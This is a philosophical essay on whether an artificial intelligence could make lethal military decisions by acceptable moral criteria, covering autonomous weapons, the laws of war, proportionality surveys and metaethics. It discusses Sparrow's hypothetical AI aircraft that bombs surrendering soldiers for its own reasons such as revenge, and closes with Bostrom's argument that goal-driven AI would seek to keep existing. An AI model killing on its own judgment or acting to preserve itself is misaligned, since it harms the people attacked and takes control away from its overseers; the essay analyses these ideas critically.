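# Could an Artificial Intelligence Make Lethal Decisions by Acceptable Moral Criteria?

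## The claim and the argument behind it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces already use simple ones, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Since the 2000s, philosophers, lawyers and governments have argued over whether anyone should let a machine decide to kill a human being. Some objections concern accidents, the effect on war, or who would take the blame. Another is that an artificial intelligence, because it is not human, would have a fundamentally different morality or none, and so would not share the criteria that a decision to kill requires.

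In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) described a case that closely fits this worry. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. They pose no immediate threat. Sparrow stipulates that there is no malfunction or targeting error, that the orders are clear, and that the AI knows the situation and what its bombs are likely to do. The AI also acts for reasons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it may want to frighten the enemy troops looking on, test its weapons, or avenge robots that the enemy destroyed. None of these reasons morally justifies the bombing, and a human who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

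Sparrow devised the case to ask whom a court should try. He argued that the designers could not predict what the aircraft would do because it learns, that the officer who sent it did not control its choice, and that the aircraft itself cannot suffer punishment. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call this a responsibility trilemma and reject it, arguing that whoever arms and deploys a nearly autonomous robot is responsible for its unjust killings, much as a warlord is responsible for killings by child soldiers. That dispute is about blame, but the case also matters for the question of values because the aircraft gets every fact right and still goes wrong, so the fault lies in what it counts as a reason to kill.

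Sparrow's aircraft has bad reasons for killing, but this does not show that the fault comes from being a machine. At least one of those reasons, revenge, also leads human soldiers to kill. In a 2013 UN report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, listed revenge, panic, spite and fear among the human failings that robots would typically not have.

### What kind of machine

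Most autonomous weapons are very different from Sparrow's aircraft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to promote and strengthen the laws of war, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an autonomous weapon need not use AI. (The ICRC wants states to agree binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.) A landmine counts as an autonomous weapon because, after someone lays it, whether it explodes depends only on what it senses, but it has no values to assess.

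The word "autonomous" causes much of the confusion. Heyns warned that it means nothing like free will when applied to robots. Philosophers use a more demanding notion, moral autonomy, which is the capacity to reflect on one's own values and accept, revise or reject them. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes moral autonomy as the capability to choose the principles and goals that guide one's life, and says that near-future military robots lack it: "They inherit their goals from us."

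Governments have also defined autonomous weapons differently. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Christian Enemark's evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, contrasts the American definition, which covers any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, with a British one that required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The British definition seems to cover only highly sophisticated future AI. Enemark presumes that the Ministry of Defence had such a system in mind when it said it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

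A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Adult humans normally are moral agents, unlike landmines. Sparrow expects advanced military AI to fall in between, in a grey area where he also puts child soldiers, who can choose and act but are not fit to bear full responsibility. Others leave agency out of the definition of autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats agency as so rich a concept that requiring it would exclude everything short of science fiction. A reference entry, *Warfare* (2026), treats a possible machine that weighs the merits of its own actions as a separate case, and adds that no such system exists yet. But if the argument from alien morality is sound, it should apply to that machine as well as to today's.

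A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text, and usually train further to behave as they intend. Someone can already describe Sparrow's surrendering soldiers to a language model, ask whether the aircraft may bomb them, and get a verdict with reasons. Researchers can therefore measure the model's moral judgments, which they can't do with a landmine or a missile, though the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. The model need not be part of a weapon, and answering the question does not make it a moral agent.

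### The argument in four premises

A lethal decision is the choice to have a particular person or group attacked with force likely to kill, as distinct from carrying out a choice that somebody has already made. The decision criteria are the considerations that settle whether a killing is permissible, together with the weight each one gets. That the soldiers have surrendered is one such consideration, and in Sparrow's case it ought to have been enough to stop the attack. Core morality means the basic values from which an agent's more specific moral judgments follow. With these terms the argument runs:

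1. A lethal decision is permissible only if whoever makes it applies certain criteria.
2. Those criteria rest on a core morality that people hold because they are human.
3. An AI would hold a different core morality, or none.
4. Machine ethics, the project of making machines whose own behaviour follows moral standards, cannot supply the missing morality.

Therefore no AI should make lethal decisions.

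Parts of this argument are common in the debate. Heyns wrote that "machines lack morality and mortality" and for that reason should not have powers of life and death over humans. He also thought such decisions may call for compassion and intuition, which humans at least might possess and robots "definitely do not". The campaign group Human Rights Watch similarly argues that people treat one another humanely because they feel compassion and empathy, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would lack both emotion and ethical judgment.

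The third premise combines two rather different fears, that a machine would have a different core morality and that it would have none. A machine with a different core morality could be dangerous because it pursues its own values, as Sparrow's aircraft does when it takes revenge. A machine with no core morality cares about nothing and does whatever its design and inputs produce, so it might be quite safe in the cases its makers foresaw and go badly wrong in one they didn't. A remedy for indifference might not prevent hostility, and evidence that a machine has no values of its own counts against the idea that it has alien ones.

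The argument also assumes that nobody can reliably apply the criteria for killing without holding the core morality they come from. Its defenders seldom state this assumption, but the argument needs it, because people can apply standards they do not share. A judge, for example, can apply a statute she thinks is mistaken. If a machine could do the same, it could apply the right criteria to surrendering soldiers without holding the values that led humans to adopt them. The assumption has some appeal, because the judge relies on her ordinary moral sense when the statute is vague, and a machine with no morality would have no such sense to rely on.

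The conclusion is also broad enough to cover every AI that anyone could build, so showing that present machines fail would not prove it. A single possible machine that met the criteria would refute it, even if nobody yet knew how to build that machine.

### Bellaby's version

The political theorist Ross Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, gives one of the clearer statements of the middle of the argument. He asks what it would take for an AI to work out its own ethics instead of running on ethics that a programmer chose. The standard philosophical account of how people do this is what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares general principles with firm judgments about particular cases and revises each in light of the other until they fit. Bellaby objects that the method needs something to start from. He argues that humans bring certain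 considerations to it "by virtue of the human condition", while an AI brings nothing because it "has no inherent sense of value", either of itself or of anything else. In his view, an AI also has no right to life of its own from which to understand anyone else's, so programmers have to put value in.

Bellaby thinks the same is true of attachment. A person may reasonably treat a threat to her own life as more pressing than an equal threat to a stranger, and may fight for her own community even when defending it kills more people than it saves. An AI would have no such ties unless someone built them in, and a machine that gave every life equal weight could be unable to decide where a human would not be. Impartiality is an odd sort of defect, since many moral philosophers regard it as an achievement and Bellaby notes that the just war tradition assumes some of it. Still, it illustrates how a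 machine's core morality might differ from a human one without being cruel.

If Bellaby is right, a machine's values would have to come from its programmers. The argument needs more than this, because it does not follow that the programmers will put in the wrong values or that the machine will apply them badly.

Bellaby does not deny that autonomous machines can carry out ethically justified decisions and actions. He allows that in theory a machine could mimic human judgment and reach similar decisions in any given situation. He also grants that an AI trained to copy a human who only ever carries out justified acts of war is possible in theory, "though clearly not in practice". The obstacles he lists are practical: programmers cannot foresee every situation, a machine that learns has to guess in the gaps between its examples, and the law of war is often vague. He thinks that dwelling on the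 ideal case is likely to help commanders avoid responsibility for harm they cause.

So Bellaby bases his own case against these weapons on responsibility and a dilemma, not on alien values. An AI bound by its programming is not a full moral agent, while one free to reject its programming would be too unpredictable to arm. His work offers useful support for the second and third premises, but he reaches his conclusion by a different argument.

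### Verdicts, reasons and standing

"Acceptable criteria" could mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different ones in mind. It could mean that the machine reaches the same verdicts as a good human judge, or that it reaches them for the same reasons. It could also mean that the machine has the standing to decide at all, as a court, unlike a well-informed bystander, has standing to pass sentence.

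Variations on Sparrow's aircraft example can separate the verdict, the reason for it, and the standing of whoever decides. If the aircraft spares the surrendering soldiers only because live prisoners are useful for an exchange, its verdict is correct but its reason is bad, since it would have bombed them had the exchange fallen through. If it spares them solely because they have surrendered, the verdict and the reason are both right, but someone might still object that the men's lives should never have depended on a machine's choice. A human commander who orders the bombing has whatever standing the laws of war confer on commanders, but reaches the wrong verdict.

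People who care mainly about verdicts usually compare machines with actual soldiers. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* sets out the position of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who asks that machines perform better than the average human soldier, not that they be morally perfect. Arkin relies mainly on a US Army medical study from the Iraq War, which recorded troops admitting to war crimes, witnessing unreported crimes by others, and not knowing what a war crime was. A machine with no morality could in principle meet a standard based on verdicts.

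The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that deploying these weapons would be wrong even if the machines made moral decisions as good as ours, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons. A short reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound. Both sides can accept Arkin's comparison in full and still disagree.

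Heyns raised the question of standing. Even if these weapons could comply with the law of war and would save lives on average, he thought one would still have to ask whether it is "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, and that if it is, no level of technical competence could make up for it. The ICRC expressed a related concern in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), about the loss of human agency in decisions to use force and the loss of human dignity. Such objections are hard to state precisely, and Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to combatants whether a machine or a human kills them.

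Public opinion research has begun to separate these attitudes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measured opposition in principle by asking whether people agreed with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The researchers wanted to capture opposition that does not depend on battlefield performance or civilian harm. But their questions do not show why people object. A respondent could agree with all three statements because she thinks a machine has no standing, or because she thinks it would have the wrong values.

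An argument against one of the three does not affect the others. Proof that machines will always make more bad decisions than humans would settle the question of verdicts, but not whether a machine could act for a moral reason. Nor would proving that no machine can act for a moral reason show that it would bomb the wrong people. The argument from alien morality bears most directly on reasons. It applies to verdicts only if we also assume that bad or missing values will show up in what the machine does, and it hardly bears on standing. Heyns's remark about "morality and mortality" combines two objections. A machine that somehow acquired human morality would still not be mortal, so anyone who thinks that only those who can die may decide to kill would still object.

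### Objections of a different kind

Two well-known objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on the machine's values. One concerns sensors. Bellaby cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who argued that cameras, lasers and infrared detectors might show that something is human but little else, and so could not distinguish fighters from civilians. A machine with excellent values and poor sensors would kill the wrong people by mistake, and better equipment would fix this problem. Sparrow deliberately excluded this problem from his case.

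The two problems can look alike in practice. Enemark gives the example of a system that detects the shape of a rifle. Detecting the shape is a sensing problem, but judging who is carrying the rifle and why requires an understanding of context that he thinks no AI can have. Only the second problem is relevant to whether a machine could apply the right criteria.

The other objection concerns arms races and the ease of going to war. A post on the ICRC's blog, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), warns that small advantages in speed and lethality compound, widening the gap between those who can build such weapons and those who cannot. Heyns feared that governments would use force more readily once they no longer had to risk their own soldiers. These may be better reasons for a ban than anything about alien morality. They concern what states would do with such a machine, so they would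 apply just as much to one whose moral judgment was flawless.

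## The criteria a decision to kill must meet

The argument's first premise refers to criteria for killing but doesn't list them. One list comes from the law of armed conflict, and another comes from just war theory, the branch of moral philosophy about when people may fight a war and what they may do in it. The two lists overlap heavily, but some philosophers think the law permits soldiers to kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to live.

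### What the law requires

The main text is a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. Its basic rule, known as distinction, is that an attacker may target fighters but not civilians. Article 48 requires the warring parties to "distinguish between the civilian population and combatants" at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. A building or vehicle counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers "a definite military advantage".

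A person's status can change during a battle. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 41, fighters gain protection if the enemy captures them, if wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves, or if they clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they then do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. Sparrow's soldiers qualify for this protection. It extends to anyone whom the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, so failing to notice a white flag does not automatically excuse an attack. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one, although the treaty does not specify how much doubt is required.

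An attack on a lawful target may still kill civilians nearby, and the rule of proportionality limits how many. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander who had good reason to think a building was empty has not broken the rule if civilians turn out to be inside. The international lawyers Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that state practice has made the rule part of customary law, which also binds states that never joined the treaty and applies in civil wars.

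"Necessity" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (Schuller, 2019) gives the military lawyer's meaning, which is mainly a permission to attack targets that are indispensable for defeating the enemy, provided the attack is not otherwise illegal. Philosophers usually mean a restriction, under which a killing is unnecessary, and so wrong, if a less harmful action would achieve the same end.

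Article 57 of the Protocol sets out much of that restriction as precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

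The ICRC treats precautions and proportionality as separate conditions, both of which an attack must meet. Bombing an important arms depot at noon may well be proportionate even if it would kill two passers-by, but it is still unlawful if the attacker could wait until midnight, when the street is empty, without losing any military advantage.

### Walzer and McMahan

These rules bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defends this equality as moral as well as legal. He argues that soldiers seldom choose the wars they fight in. Many are conscripts, and most believe what their governments tell them. Soldiers on both sides become a danger to their enemies by taking up arms, and so lose the right not to be attacked. They may therefore kill each other, and the leaders who start an unjust war are responsible for that crime.

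Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), replies that a person is liable to be killed, meaning that killing them would not wrong them, only if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. Being dangerous is not enough. A guard who draws a gun on an armed robber becomes a danger to the robber, but the robber does not gain a right to shoot, because someone who resists an unjust attack is not responsible for a threat of unjust harm.

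Suppose a country invades its neighbour to seize its oilfields. A soldier defending the border fires on the advancing column, and a tank gunner kills him. The gunner sincerely believes his government's story about a threatened minority. On Walzer's view the gunner has done nothing wrong, but McMahan holds that the defender kept his full right to life, so the gunner's honest mistake may reduce his blame but does not make the killing permissible.

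The two views can also differ on civilians. McMahan's best-known example is the executives of the United Fruit Company, who lobbied for the American-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954. He argues that they were more responsible for the coup than ordinary soldiers were, and so could in principle have been liable to attack if attacking them would have prevented it. Walzer would protect them because they were civilians. Seth Lazar objects to McMahan's argument on the grounds that if a little responsibility is enough for liability, many taxpayers and voters are liable to attack, and if it takes a lot, many soldiers fighting for an unjust cause are not liable either.

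McMahan does not want to rewrite the law along these lines, because both sides normally think they are in the right and would both claim a legal privilege meant for the just side. Skerker and colleagues similarly observe that no international body can say definitively which side's war is just, but they use this to support Walzer's kind of equality. Some of them think this equality is morally correct, not just a convenient legal arrangement.

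The dispute affects what a machine must be built to do. A machine that followed Walzer would need to recognise enemy soldiers and leave the cause of the war to politicians. One that followed McMahan would first have to judge whether its own side's cause was just, and in the oilfield invasion it should refuse to fire at all. Reputable human philosophers hold both positions, so neither machine would have alien values.

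### A proportionality case with numbers

This example uses invented figures to separate the facts from the value judgment. A rocket launcher beside an apartment building is aimed at a town, where it will kill ten people if it fires. It has an 80% chance of firing if left alone, and an air strike has a 75% chance of destroying it in time. The strike would therefore save an expected 10 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 6 lives. Ten civilians live in the building. Each has a 40% chance of being at home, and the strike has a 50% chance of killing anyone who is, so it would kill an expected 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 civilians.

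All of these inputs are factual estimates. They may be hard to make, but better intelligence would improve them, and there is a right answer to how many people live in the building. They don't settle whether two expected deaths are excessive for the sake of six lives. That depends on the largest number of civilian deaths that is acceptable per life saved, which we can call *k*. The strike is proportionate if the expected deaths are no more than *k* × 6. Two officers can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about the strike. An officer who accepts one death for every two lives saved has a *k* of 1/2 and a limit of three deaths, and may strike, while an officer whose *k* is 1/4 has a limit of 1.5 and may not.

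Precautions raise the same problem. Suppose that waiting an hour, until most of the residents have gone to work, would cut the chance that each is at home to 10%, but would cut the chance of destroying the launcher in time to 50%. Expected deaths in the building would fall from 2 to 0.5, and expected lives saved would fall from 6 to 4. The stricter officer could approve the delayed strike. But total expected deaths, in the town and the building together, are 4 for striking now and 4.5 for waiting. Someone who only wants the fewest deaths should strike at once, while someone who thinks that killing a bystander is worse than failing to save one has a reason to wait.

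Real cases are harder because military advantage rarely consists of lives saved. The decision-maker must somehow compare a destroyed radar or a captured hill with dead civilians. McMahan adds that if a side is fighting for an unjust end, progress towards that end has no value to set against the deaths it causes.

Schuller thinks most military leaders would reject bombing an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof. He thinks they would also reject a ban on every attack that might kill a single civilian, because an army under that ban would lose. Between these extremes, he says, people cannot agree where to draw the line. The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls the number that would set this line a coefficient. In *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about his research with the philosopher Daniel Statman and others, he says that nobody can state what it should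 be, and that the researchers had hoped experts would help them find it.

### How far people share the criteria

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of whether humans agree about proportionality. It compared 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two planned attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small airbase. The researchers stipulated that the military advantage could not be gained with less harm, because people often confuse proportionality with necessity.

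Those who considered the target legitimate then had four options. They could allow the attack only if it put no civilian lives at risk, allow it at almost any cost in civilian lives, name a maximum number of deaths, or reply that they had no reasoned answer. An earlier report on the same experiment, by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, gives the numbers that people named:

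| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Airbase: median | Airbase: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Even after setting aside the most extreme half of the academics, one expert would allow ten times as many civilian deaths as another for the same headquarters. The experts disagreed this widely even though they understood the principle. They chose the two extreme options less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, which the public did not reliably do. Americans in both expert groups gave higher numbers than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. Mentioning a figure of 30 deaths in the question also shifted the academics' answers,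 but had no detectable effect on the officers' answers.

The experiment probably overstates how much of the disagreement is about values. The academics' figures for the headquarters come from only 66 people, and respondents had to imagine how much the target mattered. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who commented on the 2019 report, attributes the spread partly to differing estimates of the military advantage, and partly to the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions. He suggests translating the advantage into lives saved where possible, and asking whether we would accept the same attack by the enemy on our own civilians.

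Another commentator, Amichai Cohen, thinks it is a mistake to look for a number that defines "excessive" civilian harm. In his view, the drafters left the word vague on purpose, and civilians get their real protection from the duties to gather intelligence, plan carefully and give warnings. He notes that no international court has convicted anyone purely because too many civilians died.

An earlier experiment, summarised in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, separates facts from values more cleanly. In it, 331 practising lawyers and legal academics judged a plan for a targeted killing, with the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm varied at random. Both changes moved the lawyers' judgments in the expected direction, but their politics also made a difference. The average probability of finding the plan proportionate was 90.9% for "hawks", 78.1%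 for "centrists" and 52.1% for "doves". The facts seemed to affect each group in much the same way. The groups differed mainly in their baseline readiness to find the plan proportionate, which is roughly what one would expect if they had different values of *k*.

Distinction ought to be less controversial, but soldiers under strain do not always accept it. In the US Army study that Arkin relies on, a mental health team gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. In each group, 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants, for instance by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade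 for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

The survey measured attitudes among troops fighting insurgents who wore no uniform, and it did not cover when the troops would shoot. A soldier too angry to want to treat local people with respect may still hold fire when a civilian walks past. It is harder to discount the finding that some troops would treat every non-combatant as an insurgent, because that attitude mostly disregards the distinction between combatants and civilians.

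This is a problem for the argument from alien morality, which assumes that humans share criteria that machines would not. People seem to share only general rules against aiming at civilians, killing a great many of them for a trivial gain, and allowing more harm without a more important goal. A machine that allowed 60 deaths at the headquarters could hardly be called inhuman when some respected experts would allow 50 and others 500. The general rules still prohibit a good deal, including what Sparrow's aircraft does.

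*In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up article, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It proposes using virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it displays, to assess proportionality. The focus would shift from how many deaths a target is worth to what a decent commander would do, so the criteria would depend partly on who is deciding.

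### Criteria that refer to the killer

Self-defence is the most familiar justification for killing that depends on the killer's own situation. A soldier may shoot someone who is about to shoot him, but a machine has no life to defend. This difference matters less than it might appear, because much killing in war is not immediate self-defence and a machine could still protect other people, as in the rocket case. A machine could also hold fire where a frightened soldier would not, since it risks only equipment. More precautions are feasible for an attacker that can risk going closer to look.

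The legal theorist Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that soldiers' permission to kill each other depends on their exposing each other to risk. If only one side is in danger, he thought, that permission begins to fail, and the stronger side should act more like a police force, which may use force only against the guilty. On this view, killing by an army of machines would be hard to justify however good the machines' judgment was. But the same objection applies to drone pilots and to ships' crews who fire cruise missiles at a country that cannot fire back, and most people do not think these weapons are wrong for that reason.

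The philosopher Linda Eggert, writing mainly about AI built for specific tasks, argues that machines may have to meet different criteria from ours. People are allowed to give their own lives some priority, and we partly excuse soldiers who kill the wrong person out of fear or because they had no time to find out more. She thinks neither point applies to machines, so the rules for autonomous weapons should be considerably stricter than the rules for soldiers.

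Eggert also asks whether an innocent person killed by an autonomous weapon has had their rights violated. On the usual view, someone violates a right only by breaching a duty, and a machine has no duties. The victim would then seem to have suffered only bad luck, as if struck by lightning, and Eggert finds that conclusion unacceptable. The natural reply is that whoever built or deployed the weapon breached a duty. Eggert worries that this may not cover cases where the machine acted with enough independence, and she leaves the question open.

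Her own argument against delegating lethal decisions rests on what she calls moral receptiveness, which is noticing that a situation raises a moral question, being able to reason about it, and caring about getting it right. She argues that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgments only to agents that can want to do the right thing. She considers this a pro tanto reason against delegation, one that always counts but can be outweighed, for example if machines would save enough lives.

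Skerker and colleagues make the most developed attempt to treat the killer's nature as a criterion. They explain the equality of soldiers on both sides by modelling each soldier as giving up the right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules. In this model, soldiers give up the right as part of a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and in return gain permission to target enemy soldiers.

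They next claim that one can give up a right in this way only to a being that has duties. Such a being must have interests of its own and be able to see when other people's rights require it to hold back. The researchers think a machine could follow moral rules without grasping that they are moral rules rather than rules for playing a game or matching a shirt to a tie. They argue that one must know what one's own life is worth to appreciate what a life is worth to someone else, and that a machine with no projects and no sense of its own mortality cannot know this. They conclude that no soldier has given a machine permission to target him.

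The officer who deploys the machine cannot give it this permission either. Skerker and colleagues argue that permission to target enemy soldiers does not include permission to pass the targeting to a machine that could never have been given that permission itself, just as a client who lets her accountant see her financial records has not agreed to let him send them to another firm. Rifles and submarine-launched missiles do not raise this problem because the person who chooses the target has duties and can reflect on what the choice means, even when the target is far away.

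The argument implies that even a machine that attacked only enemy soldiers, spared everyone who surrendered and never killed too many civilians would wrong every soldier it killed. This gives a clear meaning to the objection that a machine has no standing to decide.

The argument depends largely on the idea that soldiers waive their rights against each other. Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that real soldiers do not do this expressly. They model soldiers as if they did partly because the arrangement benefits both sides, but a soldier might benefit even more from facing a machine that never missed a surrender. They would answer that the benefit is irrelevant, because it is a category mistake to waive a right in favour of something that has no duties. McMahan's followers can reject the argument at an earlier step. They think soldiers on the unjust side lose their protection through what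 they do, not through any reciprocal arrangement, so it is much less clear why the kind of attacker should matter.

Skerker and colleagues offer the argument partly to explain why so many people find these weapons repugnant, and do not claim that it settles whether anyone may use them. They also say that one of them does not share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist.

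### The naked soldier

In a section of *Just and Unjust Wars* on "naked soldiers", Walzer collects cases in which a soldier doesn't shoot a lawful target. The poet Robert Graves was sniping in the First World War when he saw a German taking a bath behind the lines. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but a man in that state looked to him too much like a fellow creature. The Italian officer Emilio Lussu could not bring himself to shoot an Austrian who was lighting a cigarette. He offered the rifle to his corporal, who also refused.

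None of these targets had surrendered or been wounded. Walzer considers a soldier a legitimate target even while he bathes or smokes, so he does not think that the men who held their fire had a duty to do so, or that Graves's sergeant did anything wrong. Their restraint was a kind of mercy beyond what the rules require, and it came from suddenly seeing the enemy as a person.

A machine that applied distinction, necessity, proportionality and precautions perfectly could still kill the bather, as the sergeant did. If Walzer is right, this would not show that the machine had the wrong criteria, because the criteria a decision to kill must meet do not require sparing him. The lack of mercy would still be a real loss to him. It is hard to say how much that loss should count against machines, since human discretion can also make soldiers harsher, as the soldiers' answers in 2006 show.

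## Whether core morality depends on being human

The second premise of the argument from alien morality is that the criteria for killing rest on a specifically human core morality, and the third is that an AI would not share it. Testing these premises means asking where moral values come from. That question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy about what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Most of the important texts do not mention machines, and several were written before computers existed.

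### Darwin's bees

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed nearly as far as ours. Social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its fellows, sympathise with them and help them. As its memory improves, it keeps recalling times when a brief urge such as hunger overrode those instincts. The social instincts outlast the urge, so the memory leaves the animal dissatisfied. Language then lets the group tell each member what it expects, and habit strengthens obedience.

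What troubles the animal's conscience depends on its instincts. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. These people would still feel that they ought to do some things and not others, but their core morality would approve of killings that ours condemns.

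Darwin's theory also allows for a machine with no morality. In his account, intelligence turns social instincts into a conscience but does not create those instincts, so a highly intelligent machine without them would have nothing from which to develop a conscience.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a "superior bee" would want a milder solution to the hive's population problem. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had practised female infanticide. Sidgwick assumed that greater intelligence brings gentler values, as do people who expect a sufficiently clever AI to be good. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the bees' brutality moral, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project. But Darwin was explaining why such creatures would believe they had a duty to kill, which does not make the belief true.

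### Street on evolved values

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) applies similar reasoning to the values people actually have. Across cultures, people tend to agree that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return kindness, and that they have reason to shun or punish someone who deliberately harms them. Creatures who believed the opposite would have run off cliffs and attacked their offspring, and so left few descendants.

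Street thinks natural selection favoured basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, rather than moral beliefs themselves. Other animals share some of these tendencies. A chimpanzee, for example, seems to feel drawn to help another that has groomed it. In people, these tendencies influence the judgments they reach by thinking and talking, along with culture and reflection. If we had evolved like lions, men would often feel that a situation called for killing another man's children, women would not hold it against them, and our considered morality would probably be different too. Street calls the evolutionary details speculative but thinks the outline is sound.

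Street argues that careful reflection cannot free a thinker from these origins, because people can test a value only against their other values. If the values they start with are unrelated to moral truth, reflecting on them is like "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools". This supports Bellaby's point that reflective equilibrium needs something to start from. An AI that started with very different values and reflected carefully would probably reach a more consistent version of those values rather than ours.

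Street's account, though, ties a creature's values to the history that produced them, including culture and upbringing, rather than to being human. The criteria for killing also go against some of the tendencies on her list. Sparing a captured enemy who killed one's friends means resisting the urge to retaliate, and giving weight to the deaths of foreign civilians means resisting the urge to favour one's own side. A machine wouldn't need those urges to apply distinction or proportionality, but it would still need something to make it treat strangers' lives as important.

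### Hume on moral feeling

Sentimentalists hold that moral judgment rests on feeling. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume rejected the view that reason alone reveals right and wrong, and therefore reveals the same things to every rational being. He thought reason can establish facts and compare ideas, but that we tell virtue from vice by the feelings they cause in us, so morality "is more properly felt than judg'd of".

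This could explain how Sparrow's aircraft can get every fact right and still bomb men who have surrendered. It knows that they are helpless and that the bombs will kill them, but it has no feeling against killing helpless men. In his later book, *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume compares the "cool assent" people give to a truth with the way honour and fairness move them to act. He thought that if people lost all warm feeling towards virtue and all disgust at vice, morality would no longer guide their lives.

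In the same book, Hume suspected that reason and sentiment both contribute to almost every moral conclusion. Someone deciding on an air strike would use reason to estimate how many people are in the building, and feeling would make their deaths matter. Hume thought the relevant feeling was probably one that nature had given to all humans, but sentimentalism requires only that a moral judge have suitable feelings. Darwin thought that dogs have something very like a conscience. A machine with the right feelings would also qualify as a moral judge under sentimentalism, if machines can have feelings.

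### The argument from mortality

The soldiers Sparrow describes could lose their lives, and some philosophers doubt that a being with no life to lose could understand what that means. Skerker and colleagues rely on this idea when they discuss who can waive rights in favour of whom, but it also supports a more general argument. On this argument, killing is a grave wrong because of what it takes from the victim, and only someone with something similar at stake can understand how much that is. A machine cannot die or suffer, so it might know the rule against killing but would not understand the reason for it.

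One problem with this argument is that no soldier has experienced death either. People learn what death takes away by imagining the end of their own lives, by grieving, and by listening to others. On one common view, death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would otherwise have had. A machine could know a lot about what a particular man would lose, such as the chance to see his daughter grow up. People also understand losses they cannot suffer themselves. A childless doctor can understand what a child's death means to its parents, perhaps not fully, but well enough to take it seriously in a decision.

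An AI might also have something at stake. Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that many agents with goals about the future would have a reason to stay in existence, because they could then help achieve those goals. However, software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, so losing one would be very different from a person losing their only life.

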